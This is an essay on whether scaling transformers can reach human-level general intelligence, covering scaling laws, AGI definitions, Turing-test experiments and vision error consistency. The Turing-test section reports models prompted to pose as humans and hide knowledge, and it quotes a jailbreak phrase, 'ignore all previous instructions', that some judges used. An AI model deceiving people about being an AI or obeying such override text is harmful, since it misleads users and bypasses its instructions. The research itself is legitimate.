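# Can scaling models with little built-in structure reach human-level general intelligence, and do Turing-style tests show that it can?

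## The scaling claim and the terms it depends on

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict text. Their developers build in almost no knowledge of the world, and don't supply a list of objects, a grammar or an account of what causes what. The network starts as random numbers, which training adjusts over trillions of words until the network is good at predicting what comes next. ChatGPT and its rivals were built on this method, and similar networks now handle images, sound and video. For several years, the most reliable way to improve these networks was to make them larger and train them on more data.

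Some of these systems can now pass for human. In one controlled experiment, judges chatted with a person and a model side by side and took the model for the person in 73% of games. Yet many surveyed researchers doubt that further scaling will lead to general intelligence. These findings conflict only if passing for human in a chat is the same as having general intelligence, or close to it. The disagreement is also partly about words, because "structure", "scaling" and "general intelligence" each have several meanings.

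### What a transformer assumes

Almost all of these models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer's attention step, the network compares the vector at each position with the vectors at earlier positions, scores how relevant each one is, and mixes in their contents in proportion to the scores. This lets the vector for "she" pick up information from a name earlier in the sentence. A small ordinary network within the layer then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the parameters, the numbers used in all these steps, to make the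 token that actually came next slightly more probable.

A transformer needs little change to process images. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), the paper that introduced the vision transformer, splits an image into square patches and treats them like words in a sentence. An image of H by W pixels yields N = HW/P² patches, each P pixels on a side. For example, a colour image 224 pixels square, divided into 16-pixel patches, becomes a sequence of 196 patches, each a list of 768 numbers. A standard transformer then processes the sequence.

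The convolutional network, an older design for vision, has more built-in structure than the vision transformer. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) lists three assumptions: neighbouring pixels are more closely related than distant ones (locality), the network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears, and small features combine into larger ones in a hierarchy. The vision transformer drops the hierarchy and weakens the other two. According to the textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), designers still put in the two-dimensional layout by hand, but only when they cut the image into patches and when they adjust the position codes for a new image size. The transformer has to learn every other spatial relation from data, including which patches are next to each other.

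The patches can be removed too. The 2024 paper made every pixel a token, which removes locality entirely, and the results were better than those of comparison models with built-in locality in all three settings tested. The drawback is that this takes much more computation, because attention compares tokens in pairs and the 224-pixel picture would become 50,176 tokens instead of 196.

A transformer for text also has a fair number of assumptions built in. Attention assumes that the useful information lies in relations between parts of the input, and that any two parts may be relevant to each other. Attention alone ignores order, as *Transformers in Healthcare* (2023) explains, so it would not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Designers therefore add position codes to the vectors. Tokenisation fixes the units of language before any learning starts. The training objective, next-token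 prediction, gives every token equal weight, whether it is a comma or part of the last line of a proof. Designers also choose the data, depth, optimiser and learning rate. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a self-published monograph sceptical of scaling, estimates that a typical applied project involves fifty to several hundred such human decisions. The decisions Kriuk lists are real, but the monograph gives no count to support the figure.

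A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data. Every learner needs some, so "structure-agnostic" is a matter of degree. A transformer has built-in structure for sequences, tokens and relevance, but none for objects, causes or noun phrases.

### The scaling law

Scaling means increasing a model's parameters, training data and computation while its basic design stays the same. The case for it rests on a regularity: as these quantities grow, prediction error falls along a smooth curve that researchers can fit in advance on small models. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a DeepMind study that trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the formula

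L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on finite data. A and B set the size of the two penalties, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from fitting the curve to results rather than from theory.

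The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and found that the formula with the published constants fitted them badly. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents for publication had made the fit worse. Their refit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

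The corrected formula predicts diminishing returns at every scale. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula puts its loss at about 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor. Multiplying both parameters and data by ten, which takes roughly a hundred times the computation, lowers the loss to about 1.89. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the right token then rises from about 14% to about 15%, and no amount of scaling would lift it much above 16%. Halving the part of the loss that comes from finite model size takes about seven times as many parameters.

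The refit moved the estimated floor, E, from 1.69 to 1.82. That shift is about four-fifths of Chinchilla's distance from the floor, so arguments about how much a model has left to learn rest on an uncertain estimate. The original estimate also comes from a fit that left out some curvature Hoffmann and colleagues saw in their results at larger sizes.

The formula predicts average error over a body of text, but not which errors will go away, so it doesn't specify which abilities will improve as loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on whether the loss of small models predicts how larger ones do on particular tasks. A simple linear trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes in the set-up could alter the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists other recorded patterns,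 in which abilities appear abruptly, get worse with scale, or get worse and then recover.

The same review also reports a finding more favourable to scaling. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) showed that loss corresponds to capability when the pretraining data stays the same, even if the model's size, architecture or tokeniser changes. If that is right, built-in structure affected ability in the networks they compared only through the loss it helped them reach. But the correspondence may not hold if the data changes, so loss is weak evidence about skills that the training text rarely involves.

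### From the bitter lesson to Gato

The scaling claim predates large language models. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods that encode human knowledge, "and by a large margin". Sutton's first example is chess, where massive search defeated Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people play. Search combined with self-play succeeded in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems with hand-coded knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and vision followed the same pattern. Each time, building in knowledge helped at first and then held progress back. Sutton concludes that designers should stop building in such things as simple ways to think about space, objects,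 multiple agents and symmetries, and should build in only the methods by which a system can find them for itself.

Sutton's essay names search and learning as two methods that keep improving with more computation. A text predictor with no search uses only learning. The essay doesn't claim that larger language models will become generally intelligent, though people often cite it as if it did. Its example from vision is the convolutional network, which has locality built in. The vision transformer, which came a year after the essay, has less built-in structure and so goes further in the direction Sutton recommends. The essay's evidence consists of cases where general methods eventually won by using more computation. This supports betting on general methods but doesn't show how much computation a given problem needs.

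*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020), an essay by a pseudonymous writer about OpenAI's GPT-3, explicitly extends the scaling claim to general intelligence. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. Gwern thought the design old and crude, and so attributed this ability to the model's size. The essay's strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they need only train ever larger networks for ever more sophisticated behaviour to emerge, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all the data. The weak hypothesis, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind at the time, is that general intelligence needs the right algorithms, which researchers must invent piece by piece on the model of the brain and can then scale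 up.

Gwern argues that learning to predict text can produce something like thought, and follows a model's error, in bits per character, through the stages of training. A model that knows nothing needs 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers that to about 5, learning words to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together to a little under 3. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. After that, the model has to solve hard problems for tiny gains. A model that always gets the pronoun right in "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things" beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character, and keeping track of who is alive and who is dead in a story reduces the error by far less than that. Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits. The best models at the time were somewhat over 0.4 bits worse, and Gwern's argument is that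 this gap must include everything they still got wrong about causes, motives and logic, so a model that closed it would have to have learned those things.

The argument is good but depends on a large assumption, as Gwern acknowledges in the essay. The training signal for reasoning might be so faint that learning from it would take more text than exists. The models might need to be absurdly larger, or might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to abstract, or abstraction might need a different architecture. Gwern's reply was that GPT-3 had worked and the scaling curves had not bent, which was true in 2020 but does not show where they stop. On whether anyone had quantitatively predicted that the new abilities would appear at that size, Gwern writes, "Not that I know of." The human benchmark is also imprecise. The essay quotes Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character,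 a range wider than the gap the argument depends on.

Two years later DeepMind itself made a claim of the strong kind. Its Gato was a single transformer that played games, held conversations and controlled a robot arm. According to the Gato paper, as quoted in *Position* (2026), an agent that is capable on "a large number of tasks", and can learn still more with little extra data, "can be obtained by scaling data, compute and parameters". The wording is careful, since a large number of tasks falls well short of everything people can do. DeepMind did not test the claim soon afterwards. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern's 2022 follow-up with later notes, the Gato work ended when ChatGPT's success led Google to merge its AI laboratories and have them build a competitor.

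The scaling claim also had opponents by then. *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (2022) describes a field split into two camps and quotes Judea Pearl, a major contributor to the mathematical theory of causation, as saying of large models, "These models are castles in the air." *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) contrasts Sutton with Goyal and Bengio, who argued that reliable generalisation to unfamiliar situations requires inductive biases that generic scale does not supply.

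### Three claims under one name

Debates about scaling may concern any of three propositions. One is that scale helps, which hardly anyone now denies. Even Kriuk, who wrote a book against relying on scale, calls its success at covering many tasks "triumphant".

Another version of the claim is that scale is enough in principle, meaning that a network of the present kind would reach human-level general intelligence given unlimited data and computation. This is hard to refute but not very useful. Gwern points out that theorists already have algorithms that solve intelligence on paper but would need a computer bigger than the universe to run. To refute the claim, someone would have to show that the networks cannot represent something essential, or that no amount of the data contains it. Pearl's objection may be of this kind, because passive observation often doesn't show what causes what. However,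 text is an unusual kind of observation because it is full of people's reports of what happened when they tried something.

In practice, the claim that matters is that scale is enough with the data and computation people can obtain. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, a short and deliberately provocative survey, accepts that scale is enough in principle but objects on practical grounds: "Scale will eventually work, but eventually is doing all the work in that sentence." Hoffmann and colleagues project, by one of their methods, that a model with 1 trillion parameters makes the best use of its computation when it trains on 26.5 trillion tokens. For 10 trillion parameters, the figures are 292 trillion tokens and about 30,000 times the computation used to train Gopher, DeepMind's largest model before Chinchilla.

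Bennett's deeper worry is sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each example. Novel situations are by definition those with few examples, so a method that needs many will always do badly on them. This objection would be close to decisive if systems learned only in training, but GPT-3 surprised people by learning from a handful of examples in its prompt. A system that needs many examples in training can therefore need only a few afterwards, though how few, and for how unfamiliar a task, has to be measured. *Position*, which argues for systems of cooperating agents, cites the scaling laws themselves as evidence of a coming bottleneck. But the diminishing returns it points to are measured in loss, and predictions of task performance have an uneven record, so nobody can say with much confidence what those returns imply for ability.

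The strong scaling claim is that scaling present general-purpose networks is enough to reach human-level general intelligence. The claim is substantive only if it refers to resources we could obtain. It also depends on what "present networks" covers. Bennett classes o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason in steps before it answers, as a hybrid of learned approximation and structured problem-solving. On that view, o3's successes are evidence for something other than scale, but an advocate of scaling would see the same transformer using more computation for each answer.

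### What would count as general intelligence

Human-level general intelligence, or AGI, most simply means the ability to do the range of cognitive tasks people can do, about as well as people do them. Definitions differ on how broad that range is, how well a system must perform, and whether it matters how the system acquired its abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND drafted largely by language models and checked by humans, collects eight definitions. Three kinds are enough to show the disagreement.

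OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. Of the definitions in use, this is the easiest for scaling to meet. If most paid work resembles work that people have already written down, a model could qualify because its training data covers that work, even if it isn't much good at anything new. The definition is also vague, since "most" could mean most tasks, most jobs or most of the wage bill.

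Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) instead compare AI systems with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains taken from psychometrics, such as reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% on their scale and GPT-5 scored 57%, but scores were uneven across domains, with long-term memory among the weakest. Scaling may not close that gap, because a standard transformer's parameters stay fixed after training. A model of any size therefore loses what it picks up in a conversation once that text drops out of its input.

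A third group of researchers sees intelligence as the ability to learn. François Chollet defines it as skill at acquiring new skills, and AGI as a system that acquires them at least as well as a human. Bennett's standard is an artificial scientist that adapts at least as generally as a human one, and he takes into account how much data and energy it uses to adapt. By this standard, a model that reaches expert level after a thousand times a person's experience has skill but falls short on intelligence. Training it on more data makes it more skilled, but not more intelligent unless it also learns faster as a result.

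The choice of definition can outweigh other disagreements. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second question adds economic deployment to capability, but 69 years is still a large gap within one survey. The choice of definition also helps explain why Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig could write in 2023 that models such as ChatGPT had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, while most of their colleagues disagreed. Their claim was defensible if breadth was the only criterion.

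### Forms of the Turing test

A Turing-style test measures whether judges can tell a machine's output from a person's, without defining intelligence. Alan Turing proposed the idea in 1950, and it now has three main forms. In the two-party form, a judge converses with one partner and says whether it is a person or a machine, so the result depends partly on how suspicious the judge is to begin with. In the three-party form, which is closer to Turing's own, the judge converses with a person and a machine at once and says which is the person. Suspicion cannot decide the answer here, because one of the two is always human. In the single-response form, the judge sees one piece of output, such as a poem, an exam answer or a picture, and cannot ask follow-up questions. Many scholars think all these tests are too easy, as *The Participation Game* (2023) reports, and everyday experience with chatbots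 had convinced many people that machines had already passed. A machine wins a three-party game when the judge picks it as the person, so a machine that judges cannot distinguish from people wins half its games. If it wins well over half, judges can tell the two apart in some way but are choosing the wrong one.

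## Experiments in which judges tried to tell models from people

Early tests of GPT-4 used the two-party form. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) let members of the public question the model online. Judges accepted GPT-4 with its best prompt as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) reported a controlled experiment in which judges accepted GPT-4 as human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. Suspicion affected these figures, since judges mistook about a third of the real people for machines.

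### The three-party experiment

The 73% figure comes from a three-party experiment, first released as a preprint in March 2025 and published in the journal PNAS in May 2026. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students from the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness whom the judge had to identify. The judge chatted with both witnesses on a split screen and sent the first message in each chat. After five minutes, the judge said which witness was the person, how confident they were, and why. The analysis covered 1,023 games after exclusions. The median conversation had eight messages, so the judge typically got about four turns with each witness.

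The main models were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, each tested with two different prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and included the rules, a description of the interface and some recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to behave like a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was tested with the basic prompt only. The last machine was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. The software delayed every machine's replies according to message length so that judges couldn't identify the machines by their speed.

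| Machine | Wins with student judges | Wins with online judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) |
| Llama-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) |

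Across both groups, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona prompt and 36% with the basic prompt. Llama won 56% and 38%, respectively. ELIZA won 23% and GPT-4o won 21%.

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of its 254 games. If judges had been guessing, it would have won about 127, with a standard deviation of √(254 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 8 games. The actual result is more than seven standard deviations higher, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 67% to 78%. Each judge met this version of GPT-4.5 only once, so a few gullible judges can't explain the result.

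Llama's result is much less decisive. With the persona, it won 139 of 247 games, just under two standard deviations above the 123.5 expected if judges guessed at random (the standard deviation is 7.9). That is on the border of statistical significance, and the confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 50% to 62%.

### What "not distinguishable" means

Jones and Bergen's main criterion for a pass was that a machine's win rate should not be significantly below 50%. This counts a null result as a pass, but an experiment can find no significant difference either because there is none or because it had too few games to reveal one. For example, online judges picked the person over GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt in 58% of 76 games. With so few games, the shortfall was not significant, so the criterion would count it as a pass. At the same win rate over 254 games, GPT-4.5 would have failed.

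The criterion is also lenient for Llama with the student judges. Llama won 45% of those 108 games, with a confidence interval from about 36% to 55%. Its true win rate could be 50%, or low enough that students would identify the person almost two times in three. The paper gives two different test statistics for this comparison. The correct value, calculated from the counts, is z = −0.96 (one-sided p = 0.17), so the conclusion that the shortfall is not significant still holds.

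Inattentive judges can also produce a null result by accident, because they choose at random and any machine then wins about half its games. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. ELIZA won well under half of its games in both groups, so plenty of judges were trying and the set-up allowed them to detect a machine.

ELIZA's win rate also puts a rough limit on how careless the judges were. If attentive judges always spotted ELIZA and the rest guessed at random, its 18% win rate with the students would mean that about 37% of the verdicts were guesses. If the same share of verdicts in Llama's games were guesses, the attentive students would have picked Llama about 43% of the time, only slightly less than 45%. This calculation overstates the carelessness, because some judges who picked ELIZA gave a reason, such as that it was sarcastic or too rude to be an AI.

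Random verdicts pull a win rate towards 50%, so careless judging can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%. If anything, it would make the attentive judges' preference look weaker than it was. For this reason Jones and Bergen treat a win rate significantly above half as much stronger evidence than one that merely isn't significantly below half. One objection is that a machine that wins 73% of its games isn't indistinguishable from a person. They reply that if both witnesses were people, judges might well consistently prefer one of them because of personality or manner.

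### Why Llama did worse with students

Llama's win rate with the persona was 19 points lower with students than with online participants, a gap of about three times its standard error and so unlikely to be chance. Students did better against every machine in the table, and over all their games they found the person 61% of the time, compared with 47% for the online participants. With online participants, GPT-4.5's win rate was far above half and Llama's was closer to it, so GPT-4.5 was still a clear winner with students after a drop of six points.

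Jones and Bergen suggest that the students benefited from common ground. The judge and the human witness went to the same university, so the judge could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. Students also asked more logic and maths questions, while online participants more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. But students were more accurate with all but one of the strategies, so the choice of questions can't explain much of the gap in accuracy. The persona may also have contributed, although the experiment wasn't set up to test this. The prompt described a young person who uses slang, and in the student games the human witness often was one.

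### What judges asked and what gave the machine away

Turing imagined judges asking for poetry, sums and chess moves. In this experiment, judges most often made small talk about the witness's day or job, which they did in 61% of games. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half the games, and asked whether the witness was human in 19%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's language (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%), and many said they just had a feeling.

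Judges were most accurate when they said something strange, such as a string of random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model drop its role. Few judges did either. Judges were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen point out that a model's training text is full of descriptions of falling in love or feeling the wind, so those answers are easy to imitate. There is no standard answer to a random string of letters for a model to copy. The judges who tried these approaches may also have been better judges in general, and there were too few of them to tell which explanation is right.

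Judges were among the most accurate when they based their verdict on the witness not knowing something. People normally can't answer obscure questions, so a model has to hold back knowledge to pass as human. Judges were also accurate when they cited how the witness handled questions, such as always replying with another question.

Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of them consistently predicted judges' accuracy across the two groups. By contrast, in Jones and Bergen's 2023 test of GPT-4, judges who knew more about language models or had played more games were better at detecting the AI. Perhaps what people knew about GPT-4 was no longer much use against GPT-4.5 with a persona. But the later experiment doesn't show that people can't learn to detect it, because it gave judges no systematic practice with feedback.

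### The persona effect

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing the model's parameters. Without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, although its 12-point lead in the combined counts is probably not due to chance. This is odd, because GPT-4.5 is much more capable than ELIZA. ELIZA's rigid and sometimes rude replies don't resemble the polite, thorough style people now expect from an AI, and a modern model with the basic prompt is more likely to sound like an AI.

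Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona doesn't undermine the pass. Every AI system needs instructions, and ELIZA is nothing but instructions. A model without any prompt would fail trivially, by saying it was an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into the model, which would make a persona prompt unnecessary.

These are good arguments that the model and prompt together pass. They are less convincing about the model alone, because even the basic prompt said that the model was in a Turing test and had to seem human, yet the model still wrote in a manner that judges recognised as a machine's. It was the researchers who found the persona, by trying five prompts with seven models in an exploratory study and keeping the best. In UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen similarly says that the models can appear human but may lack "the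 ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

Jones and Bergen accept that the persona's style, such as its slang and lower-case letters, mattered. But they think it can't be the whole explanation, because a machine must seem more human than the real person in the other window, not merely plausible. However, those people had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen wonder whether they would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had received instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old.

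### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Four turns with each witness gave judges little chance to question the witness, so Jones and Bergen ran a further study in which every game lasted a full 15 minutes. They recruited 205 people from Prolific, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 instead, with the same persona prompt.

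GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), which is 2.3 standard deviations above half, with a p-value of 0.05 after correction for multiple comparisons. Llama won 84 of 151 (56%), which is consistent with guessing, and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). Judges still could not reliably find the person when they had three times as long.

Playing for 15 minutes instead of five may have helped judges a little. The win rate fell from 76% for GPT-4.5 with online judges to 59% for GPT-5, but that could be due to the change of model. Llama allows a closer comparison, because both studies used the same model, the same kind of prompt and judges from the same website. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%, though neither drop is statistically significant by itself. In the five-minute study, judges did better against Llama when the game went on longer, but in the 15-minute study the number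 of messages made no difference to accuracy. Jones and Bergen suggest that games of an hour or more, expert judges, or a reward for correct answers might make the test more demanding, but they tested none of these.

### A stricter test with an older model

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got almost the opposite result. In 37 games, one judge mistook OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo for the person. The experiment took place at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with participants in separate rooms and no time limit. The judge questioned the model and a person on two laptops, then labelled one "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN". The researchers excluded computer scientists and philosophers because Turing had said that judges should not be experts on machines.

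Temtsin and colleagues also ran a game that most experimenters leave out, in which a man pretends to be a woman and a judge tries to tell him from a real woman. Turing introduced his test through this party game, then asked whether the judge would go wrong as often when a machine took the man's place. On this reading, the standard for a machine is the man's success rate, not 50%. The judges were right in only 16 of the 37 games, so the men fooled them 57% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4-Turbo.

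Even with so few games, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4-Turbo's win rate extends only to about 14%, which is lower than ELIZA's rate with either group in San Diego. The small number of games therefore doesn't explain why the two experiments disagree, so the disagreement must come from differences between them.

Temtsin and colleagues think that time limits as short as five minutes put judges under pressure and may explain the earlier passes. Judges in their computer game took 14 minutes on average, with a median of 12, and a five-minute limit would have cut almost all of the games short. But the persona models still won more than half of the 15-minute games in San Diego, which were longer than most of Temtsin's. In Temtsin's own data, duration did not predict whether a judge was right, although this is weak evidence because judges made only one error in the computer games. Temtsin and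 colleagues answer that any fixed limit can distort the game, because a machine can use up the judge's time with long replies. That is a reasonable concern, but it is hard to see how it would raise a win rate from 3% to 59%.

The choice of model probably matters more. GPT-4-Turbo was several generations old when the paper appeared in August 2026, and related models had already done badly in three-party games. Temtsin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten, and GPT-4o won only about a fifth of its games in San Diego. They suggest that their result may extend to other language models because progress has become incremental, but their experiment tested only one model and so does not support this.

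The two teams also gave their models different instructions. The Canterbury team told GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a student at the university, answer in formal language in no more than two sentences, make frequent grammatical mistakes and drop unnecessary punctuation. They also told it to wait before answering, which a language model can't do by itself because it controls only the text. Formal language with deliberate errors is a strange way for a student to chat, and quite unlike the slang of the San Diego persona. The San Diego judges relied heavily on style, and the prompt greatly affected how well the same model did, so the Canterbury prompt alone could have made GPT-4-Turbo lose many games. Neither team tried the other's prompt, so the effects of the model and the instructions haven't been separated.

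Temtsin and colleagues are also suspicious of personas because they may lead judges to excuse poor answers. In 2014 the organisers of an event in Turing's memory announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Its developers had given it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving. Jones and Bergen similarly told GPT-4, in the prompt for their two-party tests, that it didn't know much and was bad at maths. The objection has less force in the three-party game, where making allowances for one witness means rejecting the other, though a persona that excuses ignorance still makes the machine's task easier.

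The man-imitates-woman game provides a useful benchmark by measuring how well people deceive under the same rules. If its 57% also applied to the San Diego experiment, GPT-4.5 would comfortably exceed it and Llama would roughly match it. But the judges and settings were different, and 37 games are too few to distinguish 57% from 50%. Nobody has yet tested a recent model with a good persona, no time limit and this benchmark in a single experiment. So far, the two sets of results are compatible. Some well-prompted models pass in short and medium-length conversations, and an older model with a less suitable prompt failed badly.

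### Captions, colours and eye movements

A chat mixes knowledge with style and personality, which makes it hard to say in what ways a machine resembles a person. Another team collected answers from people and machines on six narrower tasks and asked judges whether a person or a machine had produced each one. Three tasks used language: captioning a picture, giving a word associated with another, and holding a conversation. The other three used vision: naming a picture's main colour, listing three things in it, and moving one's eyes over it, with software predicting a path for the machine's version. An earlier version of the work covers 25,650 tests and 1,126 human judges, and the current version covers 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 37 AI systems. The figures for particular tasks come from the earlier version.

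Detectability here has two parts, the share of human answers that judges call human and the share of machine answers they call machine. Both are needed because a judge who calls everything human would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. A judge who guesses gets 50% on each.

On the vision tasks, judges did only slightly better than guessing. They recognised 55% of the human colour answers and 61% of the machine ones. For lists of objects, they recognised 53% of the human lists and 63% of the machine ones, and they mistook the best object detector for a human 49% of the time. For eye movements, they recognised 63% of the human paths but only 50% of the artificial ones. They mistook one model of visual search for a human in 57% of its trials.

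Live conversation was harder for the machines. When judges could choose the topic and ask about age or family, the machines had trouble expressing human values and emotions, even with a made-up personal profile. Some revealed that they were machines by saying they couldn't discuss politics as an AI. In one variation, people tried to pass as machines, and the judges identified them as human every time.

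The researchers then replaced the human judges with support vector machines, simple programs that learn a boundary between two kinds of examples. For the language tasks, the input was an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. Without the pictures, the classifier recognised 72% of human captions and 83% of machine captions, much better than people did. It recognised 90% of human and 72% of machine lists of objects, and 79% of human and 80% of machine eye movements. In the conversation task, the classifier was given one sentence at a time while people read the whole exchange, but it did about as well as people on human speakers (65%) and better on machines (67%). Human judges did better than the classifier only on colours.

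The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because the classifiers trained on labelled examples and the human judges got no feedback. When the researchers tested classifiers on machines that weren't in the training examples, performance dropped. The classifiers still beat people on captions and word associations, but did slightly worse on conversation. The differences the classifiers detected weren't obvious, since word length, sentence length, punctuation and word frequency did not clearly separate human answers from machine answers. A judge's failure to tell a machine from a person therefore partly reflects the judge's limits, because the answers can differ in regular ways that people don't notice.

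The current version of the work also reports minimal correlation between how well the AI systems imitated people and how they scored on standard measures. In captioning, for example, researchers normally score a model by how closely its output matches reference captions. The model GIT scored higher than BLIP on this measure, but BLIP was better at passing for human. The researchers explain how this can happen using a picture of a mostly hidden dog. If people mistake the dog for a wolf, a machine that answers "wolf" is wrong but imitates people well.

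### Whether vision models make the same mistakes as people

The wolf example suggests that machines can be compared with people without judges, by checking whether they make mistakes on the same images. Vision researchers adopted this approach partly because accuracy had stopped being informative. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) explains that it has become difficult to find tests on which people outperform the leading models. Two observers may both get 80% of images right but fail on entirely different ones, which would suggest that they recognise things differently.

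The usual measure is error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how accurate each one is. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they succeed and fail on exactly the same images. The measure is noisy and may need hundreds of trials for each condition, so small differences between models mean little.

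In 2021, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* used this approach on a large scale. Its 90 participants made 85,120 judgements about images that were distorted or otherwise unlike ordinary training photographs, and the researchers compared these with the judgements of models trained on between a million and a billion images. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the image sets, but they made different errors from people. Most models tended to make the same errors as each other, even when their training methods differed. Models trained on ten to a thousand times as much data often made errors more like people's. This is evidence for scaling, since nobody had to build in anything about human vision to get the improvement.

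More data has not closed the gap so far. *LAION-C* (2025) used a newer set of distorted images, made for models trained on pictures from across the web, and found error consistency with people between 0.15 and 0.45, in line with the earlier work. These values are hard to judge without knowing how much people agree with one another, which the benchmark can't measure because it has only one human answer for each image.

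Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared models' errors with people's using an existing collection of human judgements, with four participants for each distortion. They ranked 65 distortion settings by how much each one lowered human accuracy, so that, for example, a blurred image and a low-contrast one could count as equally hard. Under the most severe distortions, people were only guessing, and their errors had little in common. Under less severe distortions, with few exceptions, people agreed with one another about which images were hard more than any type of model agreed with them. The gap was smaller for the choice of wrong answer. When the distortion was mild and both were wrong, several models gave the same wrong answer as a person almost as often as two people did.

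Vision-language models, which train on images together with text, made the errors that were most consistently like people's. This fits the idea that broader training makes errors more human, but it doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because these models differ from the others in both the kind and the amount of data they learn from. The study also doesn't settle whether built-in structure helps. Its abstract reports that convolutional networks resembled people more than vision transformers did under mild distortion and less under severe distortion, but its introduction reports the reverse.

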